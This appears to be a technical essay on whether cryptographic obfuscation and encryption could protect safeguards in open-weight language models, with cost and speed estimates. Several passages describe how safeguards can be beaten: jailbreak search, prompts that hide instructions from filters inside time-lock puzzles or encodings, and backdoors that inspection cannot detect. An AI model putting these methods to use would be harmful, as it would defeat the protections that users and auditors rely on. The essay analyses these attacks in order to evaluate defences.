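Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer trained on 10 trillion tokens and a student of the same size becomes nearly as good after 100 billion tokens of answers. Then *s* is about one per cent of *T*. If the student needs ten times as many answers, *s* is about ten per cent of *T*. A slower protected model would increase *a*, but honest users would also have to wait longer for answers. The limit is also loose when *t* is large, for instance when the missing knowledge comes from unpublished experiments.

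### What an attacker could still do

If virtual black-box obfuscation worked for some model, fine-tuning and editing the obfuscated model would reveal essentially nothing that querying it could not. The definition covers only attacks that answer a yes-or-no question, and someone attacking a safeguard wants a whole unlocked model, but the definition still limits what that unlocked model could reveal. Suppose an attacker could alter the protected model so that it reliably gave a particular answer to a forbidden question. Each bit of that answer is a yes-or-no question about the model, so by the definition, someone with only black-box access could get each bit right almost as reliably and piece together the answer from queries.

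However, a downloaded file allows more powerful queries than a chatbot does. In the usual formal definition, a language model takes a prompt and the output so far, and returns a probability for every possible next token. Anyone who has the file can read these probabilities, write part of the model's answer themselves, and return to any earlier point to try something else. The developer could instead obfuscate the whole chat service as a single program that outputs only finished answers. This would prevent such queries, but the program would be much larger, since it would contain the model's computation for every token of the answer.

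The attacker could also search for jailbreaks for as long as he liked, with no company watching. Suppose one automated attempt in a million succeeds. A user of an online service who loses his account after 100 attempts has about a one in 10,000 chance of finding a jailbreak. Someone who makes ten million attempts on his own machines will almost certainly find one, and it should work on every other copy of the same file.

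### Filters weaker than the model

A developer might try to release a model that has no jailbreaks. Obfuscation would let the developer bundle the model with a filter that no user could remove. Whether any jailbreaks remained would then depend on the quality of the filter.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies what filters can do in principle. Its main result concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it guards. The filter's builders can query the model while training the filter, but the filter does not have full access to the model's weights when in use. It must also let through the prompts of an "innocent" generator, an algorithm that produces a large variety of harmless text.

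The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and others introduced in 1996. A sender can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that nobody can shorten, even by using many machines at once. The best-known version requires repeated squaring modulo a product of two large primes. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction. The faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from ordinary innocent text.

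Ball and colleagues prove several related results under other assumptions:

| What the filter does | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those significantly faster than the model |
| Rejects prompts, when attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| Rejects prompts, when the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time, even if they know the public key |
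| Rejects outputs | Time-lock puzzles exist | Efficient ones, including some slower than the model |
| Rewrites prompts | A watermark exists that survives the permitted edits | Efficient ones limited to those edits |

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but they prove only that there are models for which every filter of the given kind fails. The impossibility theorem for obfuscation has the same limitation. They accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses that first looked artificial have often turned out to be real. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which thieves used a supposedly theoretical flaw to take more than $60 million.

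Some direct evidence supports this reply. Vaikuntanathan cites 2025 work by Fairoze, Garg, Lee and Wang, who encoded forbidden prompts to get them past the filters of production systems, including Gemini and DeepSeek. They needed only an encoding that the model could decode and the filter could not, so no time-lock puzzle was necessary.

The result on output filters assumes that neither the model nor the filter can calculate how harmful an output is, so it is less worrying for harms that are easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to construct in those cases. Readable instructions for making a known weapon may be fairly easy to recognise as harmful, while the harm in a complicated business plan may not be.

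A developer can avoid the main theorem in two ways. One is to use a filter as powerful as the model, which would roughly double the computation needed for each answer and leave open who checks the filter. The other is to let the filter use the model's internal computations. Ball's theorems concern filters without that access, and a developer who releases his own model has its weights. But access to the internals doesn't guarantee success, since refusal training already builds the decision to refuse into the model and jailbreaks still work against it.

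### What honest users would lose

Many people download open weights to fine-tune them. A hospital that adapts a model to its records and a criminal who removes the model's refusals perform the same operation on different data. Obfuscation strong enough to stop the criminal would normally stop the hospital from fine-tuning too. The hospital could still put instructions and examples in the prompt, or distil a model of its own.

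Honest users would also be unable to inspect what they had downloaded. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that buys a model for approving loans. A dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret key activates, and sell loan applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. Testing the model on past applications would almost never reveal the backdoor. A 2022 proof had shown that a supplier can plant, in any neural network, a backdoor that is undetectable with only black-box access.

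Obfuscation defeats the obvious defence against a backdoor, which is to inspect the weights. Virtual black-box obfuscation would do this by definition, because a buyer who could detect the backdoor from the code could also detect it from queries. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that indistinguishability obfuscation, which is weaker, is enough if one-way functions also exist. In their construction, a supplier trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it. A buyer with all the weights cannot efficiently tell whether the network contains a backdoor, and someone who has seen several inputs altered to trigger it still cannot make a new one.

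Buyers might be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Vaikuntanathan describes methods for doing this that he developed in 2025 with Goldwasser, Shafer and Vafa. They apply to certain classification tasks, such as those where the correct labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. Nobody has shown that a language model's task is that simple. Until someone does, the buyer of an obfuscated model would have to trust the supplier. Outside researchers would also lose much of the access that the industry letter of July 2026 gave as a reason for publishing weights.

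## Can indistinguishability obfuscation protect a safeguard?

Barak and colleagues' counterexamples do not rule out a weaker kind of obfuscation. An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) has to make any two programs look alike if they have the same size and compute the same function. This could protect a refusal that never fails, but the guarantee no longer applies if even one prompt gets past the refusal.

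### The definition

An indistinguishability obfuscator *O* meets the same conditions on function and size as a virtual black-box obfuscator, but its security condition is different. For every efficient algorithm *D* there is a negligible function *ν* such that, for all programs *C*₀ and *C*₁ of size *n* that compute the same function,

| Pr[*D*(*O*(*C*₀)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*O*(*C*₁)) = 1] | ≤ *ν*(*n*).

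*D* receives one obfuscated program and tries to guess which original it came from. The condition compares two obfuscated programs and does not involve black-box access, so the impossibility proof does not apply. Anyone with any program for an unobfuscatable function can recover its secret, but *O*(*C*₀) and *O*(*C*₁) reveal the same secret, so *D* cannot use it to tell them apart.

Barak's group showed that an indistinguishability obfuscator exists if running time does not matter. It outputs the smallest circuit that computes the same function as the original program, choosing the first in alphabetical order if there are several. It therefore turns any two equivalent programs into the same circuit.

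This also shows how little an obfuscator that meets the definition may hide, because the smallest circuit can be very informative. Goldwasser and Rothblum give the example of ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts that check the bits of the input in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and an efficient algorithm finds it for diagrams of polynomial size. Reducing each diagram to its smallest form is therefore a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator for this class of programs, but anyone can read the password off the smallest diagram of a password check.

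### Why it is the best possible obfuscation

In 2007 Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a definition that is easier to interpret. An obfuscator is "best-possible" if anything an efficient learner *L* can extract from *O*(*C*₁) can also be extracted, by some efficient simulator *S*, from any other program *C*₂ of the same size and function. They proved in a few lines that every efficient indistinguishability obfuscator has this property:

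1. *S* receives *C*₂, obfuscates it, and runs *L* on *O*(*C*₂).
2. *O*(*C*₁) and *O*(*C*₂) are indistinguishable, because *C*₁ and *C*₂ compute the same function.
3. The output of *L* on *O*(*C*₂) is therefore indistinguishable from its output on *O*(*C*₁), since any difference would give *D* a way to tell the two programs apart.

Suppose a better obfuscator *B* hides a particular secret in *C*. A developer who has only *O* can add idle gates to *C* until it is as large as *B*(*C*). The padded program and *B*(*C*) then have the same size and function, so their obfuscations under *O* are indistinguishable. Anyone who has *B*(*C*) can compute *O*(*B*(*C*)), so *O*(*B*(*C*)) reveals no more than *B*(*C*) does. Obfuscating the padded program with *O* therefore hides the secret too.

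However, the guarantee is only relative to other programs for the same function, so if all of them reveal a secret, the best-possible one does too. The guarantee also holds only against attackers with limited computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that efficient iO secure against unlimited attackers, even for a very simple class of logical formulas, would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that most theorists believe to be infinite.

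### From the first candidate to well-founded assumptions

Nobody had a plausible efficient construction for twelve years, until Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and four others proposed the first for general programs in 2013. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation of Circuits and its Application in Security* (Li and Di, 2022) explains how it works.

The first step turns a circuit into a sequence of matrix multiplications, with one matrix for each value of an input bit, as in Wichs and Zirdelis' later method. For example, to compute whether two bits differ, the matrix for 0 can leave a pair of numbers alone and the matrix for 1 can swap them. The pair ends up swapped only if exactly one bit is 1, because two swaps cancel out. A general circuit needs 5 × 5 matrices, and a circuit of depth *d* needs at most 4ᵈ multiplications.

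The obfuscator then disguises the matrices by multiplying each one by random matrices that cancel between neighbouring steps, so that only the product of a complete sequence is meaningful. It also applies random multipliers that spoil the result if a user treats the same input bit as 0 in one step and 1 in another. Finally, it encodes every number with a multilinear map. Users can add and multiply the encoded numbers in permitted ways and test whether the final result is zero, but are supposed to learn nothing else.

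This handles only shallow circuits. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, extends it to all circuits of polynomial size. The user does most of the computation under encryption, and the obfuscated part checks that it was done correctly before decrypting the result.

The weak point of the first candidate was its multilinear map. Cryptanalysts found that the map's test for zero leaked more information than its designers intended, and the candidate's hardness assumption proved false. Li and Di still use the construction to teach the subject, but call its assumption "not very sound".

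Researchers then tried to make do with simpler maps. From 2016 Huijia Lin reduced the number of encoded values that the map had to multiply together from 30 to three. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Lin and Amit Sahai got by with two, which requires only the bilinear maps already familiar from elliptic-curve cryptography. They proved that iO exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four assumptions hold in a strong form:

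- Learning with errors is hard over the integers modulo a large prime.
- Learning parity with noise is hard over the same numbers. This problem also involves noisy linear equations, but most of the equations are exact and a few are completely wrong.
- There is a pseudorandom generator that stretches its input substantially although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
- A version of the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard in groups that have a bilinear map.

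Cryptographers had studied all four problems for years for other reasons, but a quantum computer could solve the last one. This matters more for a published model than for a short-lived message, because an attacker can keep the file until such a computer exists. Other iO proposals may resist quantum computers, but they rely on less established assumptions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) describes iO as believed to exist under well-founded assumptions but still far from practical, citing constructions from 2021, 2022 and 2024.

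### A model that refuses and a model that never learned

iO for Boolean circuits would also work for neural networks. Kalavasis and colleagues prove this by translating a network into a circuit, obfuscating the circuit and translating the result back into a network. What iO would do for a safeguard is then an inference from the definitions.

Let *R* be a model that contains the information needed to make a dangerous pathogen but refuses to reveal it. Let *N* be a model of equal size that never learned the subject and gives exactly the same output as *R* on every input, including refusals. The obfuscated versions, *O*(*R*) and *O*(*N*), are then indistinguishable.

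This would protect *R*'s hidden knowledge against fine-tuning as well as inspection. Suppose an attacker trains the obfuscated file on a thousand biology texts and then gives it a 100-question test. If it usually scored above 60 when he started from *O*(*R*) and below 60 when he started from *O*(*N*), his procedure would distinguish the two files, which iO rules out. The same argument applies to every other efficient attack whose success he can measure, so recovering a locked capability would be as hard as adding it to a model that lacks it.

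The developer would not have to train *N*, or even know how to, as long as a suitable *N* exists. This is attractive because methods for removing knowledge from a trained model often leave much of it recoverable.

But the premise is hard to meet. If the program outputs a probability for each possible next word, those probabilities have to match exactly on every text. The developer could relax this requirement by obfuscating a complete chat service that outputs only finished answers and always uses the same refusal. *N* would still have to recognise every question that *R* refuses, which may take some knowledge of the subject.

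If the premise holds, *R*'s dangerous knowledge never affects its output, so users would lose nothing if the developer removed that knowledge. But a developer usually keeps such knowledge because it has legitimate uses, such as vaccine research. In that case, *R* answers some permitted questions better than *N*, and anyone can find an input on which they differ. The best-possible property still makes *O*(*R*) as safe as the safest program of its size that gives the same answers. However, if answering the vaccine questions requires knowledge that would also help a weapon-maker, every such program contains that knowledge.

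### When one prompt gets through

Now suppose that *R* and *N* agree on every input except one jailbreak, for which *R* gives the instructions and *N* cannot. The definition of iO covers only programs that agree on every input, so it no longer applies to this pair.

Differing-inputs obfuscation, also due to Barak's group, is a stronger notion that allows the two programs to disagree on some inputs. *On Extractability Obfuscation* (Boyle, Chung and Pass, 2013) describes it as requiring that anyone who can distinguish *O*(*C*₀) from *O*(*C*₁) can also find an input on which *C*₀ and *C*₁ differ, given both programs. Formally, an algorithm picks *C*₀, *C*₁ and some auxiliary information *z*. If no efficient attacker who sees all three can find a differing input, except with negligible probability, then the two obfuscated programs must be indistinguishable to someone who has *z*.

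For a safeguard, this means that an attacker could get more out of *O*(*R*) than out of *O*(*N*) only if someone given both models without obfuscation could find a jailbreak. That person could read *R*'s weights and calculate which changes to a prompt make a refusal less likely. The developer would need a model whose jailbreaks are hard to find even with that access. Current models fall well short of this, since people find jailbreaks with black-box access alone.

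Boyle, Chung and Pass also show that ordinary iO is enough when the two programs differ on only a polynomial number of inputs. If they differ on just one, an attacker who can tell *O*(*C*₀) from *O*(*C*₁) can find that input by binary search. The attacker numbers the possible inputs from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 and builds a third program that behaves like *C*₁ on the lower half and like *C*₀ on the upper half. This program computes the same function as *C*₁ if the differing input is in the lower half, and the same function as *C*₀ otherwise. By iO, its obfuscation is indistinguishable from that of whichever program it matches, so the attacker can tell which half contains the differing input. The attacker repeats this on that half and finds the input after about *k* rounds.

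Ordinary iO would therefore be enough for a model with only a few jailbreaks that nobody could find. But a model is unlikely to have so few. If a jailbreak still works when the attacker adds any ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 to the end, it has about 10⁴⁷ variants, which is too many for a proof that removes the differing inputs a few at a time.

### Why the general form is implausible

Differing-inputs obfuscation probably does not exist for all programs. The main evidence is a 2014 paper by Garg, Gentry and colleagues, *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*.

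Their counterexample uses two small programs that check digital signatures. Each takes a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, *C*₀ outputs 0 and *C*₁ outputs 1; otherwise, both output 0. Finding an input on which they differ therefore means producing a valid signature, which is hard even for someone who has read both programs.

The attacker also receives, as auxiliary information, an obfuscated program *T* that contains the signing key. *T* accepts any program *P* up to a certain size and does the following:

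1. It computes a hash of *P*, which is a short fingerprint of its code.
2. It signs the hash.
3. It runs *P* on the hash and the signature, and returns the one-bit result without showing the signature.

*T* returns 0 when an attacker gives it an obfuscated copy of *C*₀ and 1 when he gives it an obfuscated copy of *C*₁, so he can always tell them apart, however good the obfuscator is. Yet he doesn't seem to have learned any valid signature. Each use of *T* reveals at most one bit about the signature on a new message, and Garg and colleagues prove that someone with only black-box access to *T* cannot recover a whole signature.

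The attacker has *T*'s code, though, so the argument also needs some way to obfuscate *T* that keeps the signatures hidden. Garg and colleagues conjecture that one exists. If they are right, general differing-inputs obfuscation with auxiliary information is impossible. They cannot prove the conjecture, but they point out that an efficient program that extracts a valid signature would refute it, and anyone could check the result. They knew of no such attack.

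This counterexample would not apply to a definition without *z*. But Garg and colleagues knew of no application for differing-inputs obfuscation in that form. Boyle and Pass, in *Limits of Extractability Assumptions with Distributional Auxiliary Input*, note that most applications of such assumptions need them to hold against attackers with auxiliary information.

Garg and colleagues think that differing-inputs obfuscation may still be possible for particular programs with particular auxiliary information, because their *T* is deliberately contrived. A developer could try to argue this for a specific model, but the argument would need a new assumption about that model, without years of failed attacks to support it.

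### Locks that open with a key

A safeguard that opens only for a long random key is easier to protect. Ordinary iO is sufficient with a standard technique that uses a pseudorandom generator *G* to stretch *k* random bits to 2*k* bits. The developer chooses a key *s*, puts *t* = *G*(*s*) into the program, and has it answer dangerous questions only for a user who enters some *p* with *G*(*p*) = *t*.

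If we replace *t* with a string of 2*k* random bits, an efficient attacker cannot notice the change, because *G*'s outputs look random. But almost no random string is an output of *G*, so the altered lock almost certainly has no key. The program then refuses every dangerous question and computes the same function as a model without the knowledge. iO makes those two programs indistinguishable, so the original program also protects its knowledge, even though a working key exists.

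This protects the knowledge only from people without the key. A developer could achieve the same by leaving the dangerous part out and sending it separately, encrypted, to approved users. It also does not help with an ordinary refusal, which depends on what a question means rather than on a random key, so an attacker can try to get around it by rephrasing the question.

### The OML theorems

Cheng and colleagues' OML scheme locks the whole model in this way and requires a separate permission for each input. A user with a valid permission should get an answer within a distance ε_utility of the original model's answer. Anyone else should get an answer more than ε_robust away from it, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility.

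In their security game, the attacker tries to copy the model or forge a permission. He runs for time *t* and obtains up to *N* permissions before facing a new input. The scheme is secure if his chance of succeeding on that input stays below a stated bound that depends on *t* and *N*.

Their first theorem, that no scheme withstands an attacker with unlimited computing power and permissions, has a short proof. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the attacker can query the protected model on each one and store the answers in a table. Otherwise, the attacker can keep collecting answers and fitting a new model to them until its average error is as small as desired.

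Their theorem on how many answers are enough to copy a model also limits how many permissions the owner can sell, since that number must stay below some constant multiple of the theorem's bound. If *d*, the complexity of the class of models, were ten billion and the error ε were 0.1 (both invented values), the limit would be around a trillion times the constant, which the theorem does not specify. Staying below the limit doesn't make a model secure, because the theorem covers only one way of copying and a better one may need fewer answers. Such a limit could not apply to the ordinary answers of an open model with a safeguard anyway, since anyone can get those without needing a permission.

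The remaining theorem is that iO would be enough to build a secure scheme. The simple wrapper runs the model *M* if a signature is valid and otherwise returns noise. The construction obfuscates the wrapper and the model together. Security against forgery is straightforward to show. Obfuscation does not change the function, so a permission that works on a new input must be a valid signature, and producing one would break the signature scheme.

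The part about copying is less convincing. Cheng and colleagues compare the wrapper, *C*₀, with a second program, *C*₁, that computes the same function but mixes the signature check thoroughly into the model's calculations. Under iO, the obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. They argue that an attacker who could remove the check from the obfuscated *C*₀ could also remove it from the obfuscated *C*₁, which is a contradiction because the check in *C*₁ is inseparable by construction.

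This is a contradiction only if nobody can extract *M* from *C*₁, and the proof does not establish that. Both programs give *M*'s answers to anyone with a valid signature, so both contain what the attacker wants. The best-possible guarantee does follow. If any program of that size combines the check and the model securely, the obfuscated wrapper is secure too. But this guarantee does not show whether such a program exists, which is what the theorem was meant to settle.

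A complete proof would have to compare the wrapper with a program that does not contain *M*. The two programs' outputs would differ whenever a signature is valid, so ordinary iO does not cover the comparison. Differing-inputs obfuscation might cover it, but the counterexample of Garg and colleagues is also a pair of programs that differ only on valid signatures. The attacker in the OML game can also obtain permissions, and each one provides an input on which the two programs differ. The comparison program would need to store the outputs for those inputs, but the attacker might choose them only after the owner has published the model. A proof based on specially designed signatures, similar to the random-key lock, might avoid some of these problems, but Cheng and colleagues do not attempt one. They present iO as a theoretical reference point and do not recommend it for practical use.

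### Fingerprints as a fallback

In OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues consider ready for use, the owner leaves the model unlocked but fine-tunes it to give secret responses to secret prompts, which serve as fingerprints. Companies that want to offer the model sign a licence, deposit collateral and report each use. Inspectors send the secret prompts to public services. If a service gives the secret response and the company running it has not reported the query, the company loses its deposit.

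If a company leaves a share α of its queries unreported, it passes *n* independent checks with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. A company that hides five per cent of its queries has about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 checks. Cheng and colleagues embedded roughly 1,000 fingerprints in a model of about seven billion parameters, with almost no loss of accuracy. With up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. A later method put 24,576 fingerprints into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

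This may help an owner collect fees, but it does not protect a safeguard. In presentation slides, Cheng describes OML 1.0 as having given up "loyalty", his word for control before use. He lists among its weaknesses that private use goes undetected, that the owner cannot withdraw access, and that enforcement after the fact may increase safety risks. A criminal who runs the model at home does not sign a licence or face inspection. Cheng also argues that in high-stakes cases no payment can make up for the harm.

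### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

If iO did protect a safeguard, it would do so by hiding what a model contains, which would hide a supplier's backdoor just as well. Kalavasis and colleagues begin with a crude backdoor, in which a neural network checks whether the least significant digits of its input contain a password. If they do, the network returns whatever answer the sender asked for. Anyone who reads the code can see the check and the password.

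Obfuscation hides the check for a backdoor's key. A backdoor is a lock whose key the supplier has kept, so the argument about random keys applies to it. Once obfuscated, a network with a backdoor is indistinguishable from the same network with a lock that has no key. That lock never opens, so the network behaves like an honest one, and the backdoored network is therefore indistinguishable from an honest network too.

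The result depends on honest suppliers also obfuscating their models. If only dishonest suppliers did so, buyers could treat obfuscation as a warning sign. A rule that developers must obfuscate open models to protect safeguards would remove that warning sign and help dishonest suppliers avoid suspicion. For now this risk is theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest networks in this construction must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them inefficient and rather unnatural.

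Their own construction needs no obfuscation. It applies to networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of random numbers to produce a shorter list of numbers. The later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer chooses the matrix together with a secret vector **z** that the matrix sends almost to zero, so adding **z** to any input leaves the output nearly unchanged. In one test, they altered a picture of an ankle boot by adding such a vector, and the network treated the two versions as much more alike than two ordinary pictures of boots.

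Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without **z** can efficiently find two inputs that the network confuses nearly as badly. Publishing all the weights does not reveal that **z** exists. If the first layer reduces *n* numbers to *m*, no test can detect the backdoor with an advantage much greater than √(*m*/*n*), however much computing power it uses. When *n* is 10,000 times *m*, that limit is about one per cent, ignoring smaller factors. The theorem does not cover language models in general, but it shows that an auditor cannot always rule out tampering, even with open weights.

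Obfuscation would still make it harder to audit the many models whose weights can be informative. A developer could reduce this difficulty by showing an auditor the original model and the obfuscator's random choices. The auditor could then repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the published file, but everyone else who downloaded the model would have to trust the auditor.

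## How much slower would an obfuscated model run?

The published implementations of general obfuscation handle only very small programs, so the slowdown for a language model can only be estimated. The best reference point is fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which many iO constructions use to compute on encrypted data. Language models that researchers have run under FHE are roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary ones, and an obfuscated model would be even slower.

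### What researchers have built

Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015) wrote what they believed was the first open-source implementation of the candidate obfuscation scheme that Garg, Gentry and others proposed in 2013. They measured its running time and the size of its output and concluded it was far from practical. Halevi, Halevi and colleagues (2017) implemented a simplified version of a later scheme. To make it feasible, they left out the random multipliers that force a user to treat each input bit consistently, so their obfuscator supports only programs that read each input bit once. Such a program can compare an input with a stored pattern, but a language model uses every word of its input many times.

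Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) built HOP, which obfuscates general programs to the virtual black-box standard but relies on secure hardware to get around the impossibility theorem.

The most recent work replaces multilinear maps with lattice problems such as learning with errors. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) starts from functional encryption, in which a key reveals the result of one function on encrypted data and nothing else. Earlier constructions turned this into iO by running the encryption again for every bit of the input. Diamond iO uses matrix multiplications instead, which Suegami and colleagues estimate makes that step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. Its security depends partly on a new assumption that other cryptographers have had little time to attack.

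They still describe iO as far from practical. They estimate that, for obfuscated pseudorandom functions, the improved step takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time, so the total is more than 10³³ times as long as that step. If the step took only a billionth of a second, running the program once would take more than 30 million billion years.

Suegami works on Machina iO, a project at the Ethereum Foundation's research group PSE. The roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO* includes "≥64-bit obfuscation" among its aims for 2026 and lists the project as 10 per cent complete. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, which introduces an interview with the team, calls the implementation work very early.

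### Why encryption alone is not enough

FHE normally protects a user's data from the company running the model. The user encrypts a prompt, the company computes on it without being able to read it, and the user decrypts the reply. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The user holds the only key. The system does not protect the weights, which are unencrypted on the server.

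To protect a released model, the developer would have to publish the weights encrypted. Anyone could run the encrypted model on a prompt, but the answer would be encrypted too. Giving users the key would let them decrypt the weights, so the developer would have to keep it and decrypt every answer for them, and might as well run the model online. The developer would also have to check what users sent in, because someone could submit the encrypted weights for decryption.

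As in the 2013 candidate, a small obfuscated program can hold the key and decrypt only the results of the permitted computation. The user runs most of the computation under FHE, so the obfuscated model can't be faster than an encrypted one. Nobody has proved that every possible obfuscator has this limit. In May 2026, PSE published a four-part series on similarly limited keys, called "circuit-specific decryption keys".

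### How fast encrypted language models run

Most of these systems use an encryption scheme called CKKS, which packs tens of thousands of numbers into one encrypted block. CKKS can only add blocks, multiply them and shift the numbers within them, so engineers replace the network's other functions with polynomials. A block can go through only a limited number of multiplications before it needs a slow operation called bootstrapping, which makes more multiplications possible.

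In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), each of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers takes about three seconds per token on one graphics processor (GPU), including 1.8 seconds for bootstrapping. The whole model therefore needs about 97 seconds per token. The polynomial approximations hardly affect quality. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the original model scored 71.3 per cent and the approximated one 71.6 per cent.

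Other measurements are hard to compare because some give the time to write one token and others give the time to read a prompt ("prefill"), which a model can do for all the tokens at once. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B on eight GPUs, with only the last 128 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt encrypted. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports a range across three models. For prefill, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the newest results, which improve on those in *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025). *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the average time per input by packing many inputs together, which wouldn't help someone at home asking a single question.

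*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) points out that Cachemir and Cerium don't choose each token under encryption and feed it back into the model. An obfuscated chat service that released only finished answers would have to do both. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, running this loop under encryption took 78 minutes per token before any optimisation.

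| Source | Model | Hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* | GPT-2 small | One H100 | Write one token, unoptimised | 4,668.5 s |
| *ROSETTA* | GPT-2, TinyLlama 1.1B, Llama 3 8B | GPU | Write one token | 78–408 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One A100 | Write one token | 97 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Eight RTX 4090s | Write one token | 33 s |
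| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | Read 128 tokens | 366.4 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Several GPUs | Read a prompt | 43 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | Read 128 tokens | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Eight H100s | Read 128 tokens | 25.3 s |

In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) estimate that encrypted language models run roughly four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary ones. They consider encrypted models still impractical for many uses where a person is waiting for the answer.

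### An estimate for eight billion parameters

An estimate for an obfuscated model of this size needs four assumptions:

1. The unprotected model writes a token in 0.01 seconds on one GPU, which fits the 97 seconds above and a gap of 10,000.
2. FHE makes it 10,000 times slower.
3. Encrypting the weights makes it another ten times slower. Existing systems leave the weights unencrypted, and Park and colleagues note that multiplying two encrypted matrices costs more than multiplying an encrypted one by a plain one. Ten is a guess.
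4. The obfuscated program that checks and decrypts the result takes no time at all.

The slowdown is then 100,000. Each token takes 1,000 seconds, and an answer of 500 tokens takes nearly six days.

The fourth assumption is much too generous. A program that checks a computation and decrypts its result is unlikely to be much simpler than a pseudorandom function, and the Diamond iO estimate implies that an obfuscated pseudorandom function would take impossibly long to run. The program would therefore never return an answer with current iO.

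The file would also be much larger. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 8B needs 112 terabytes once its weights are encoded for CKKS, compared with about 16 gigabytes normally. They compress this more than a hundredfold by exploiting regularities in the unencrypted weights, but encryption would probably hide those regularities. Encryption also turns each block into a pair, doubling the total to 224 terabytes, which would take about three weeks to download at one gigabit per second. A purpose-built design might pack the weights more tightly.

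Faster software could change the estimate a lot. Park and colleagues cite an earlier version of Cerium that took 295 seconds to read 128 tokens on eight H100s. The newer version by You and colleagues takes 25 seconds, also on eight H100s. That is almost twelve times faster after about a year, though further gains of that size may be harder to find. Custom chips offer a smaller gain, since on small models Jayashankar and colleagues' GPU system came within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest chip design they compared it with.

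Theoretical work has made more progress on the size of obfuscated programs than on their speed. Ananth, Jain and Sahai (2015), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation for Turing Machines*, showed that for programs with inputs of limited length, the obfuscated version can be only about twice as large as the original, though it may run more than twice as slowly.

A developer could instead obfuscate a small part of the model and publish the rest normally. Jain, Jin and colleagues study the limits of obfuscating large programs that are mostly public. If obfuscation slows computation by a factor of 100,000, the developer could protect only one weight in 100,000, or 80,000 out of eight billion, before the model took about twice as long to run. An attacker could fine-tune all the other weights, and perhaps train a replacement for the hidden part.

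### When protection costs more than it is worth

The slowdown would affect honest users every time they ran the model, whereas an attacker has to succeed only once. At 97 seconds per token, the speed of today's encrypted models, a 500-token answer takes 13.5 hours on one GPU. Three such answers would use more GPU time than the hostile fine-tuning that O'Brien's group ran against its filtered models, which took 17 hours on two GPUs.

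Let *g* be the cost of generating one token with the unprotected model, *S* the slowdown and *Q* the number of tokens that honest users generate over the model's lifetime. Together they pay an extra

(*S* − 1)*gQ*.

The attacker can break the protection at cost *B*, distil the model, or train another from scratch at cost *T*, and will choose the cheapest:

*A* = min(*B*, *Sgn* + *s* + *t*, *T*).

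The middle term is again the cost of distillation, which consists of collecting *n* tokens of answers, training the student (*s*) and teaching it the missing part (*t*).

As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. If the original training used *D* tokens, then *T* = 3*gD* and *s* = 3*gn*. Ignoring *t*, distillation becomes as expensive as training from scratch when

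*S* = 3(*D*/*n* − 1).

With the invented figures used earlier, 10 trillion tokens for the original and 100 billion for the student, this happens at a slowdown of 297. Slowing the model further would not raise the attacker's cost, because training a new model would be cheaper. If distillation needed ten times as many answers, the limit would be 27.

The next table gives both costs as multiples of the original training cost, based on the same figures and the assumption that a million users generate ten million tokens each.

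| Slowdown | Extra cost to all users | Most an attacker needs to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 33 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 1 |
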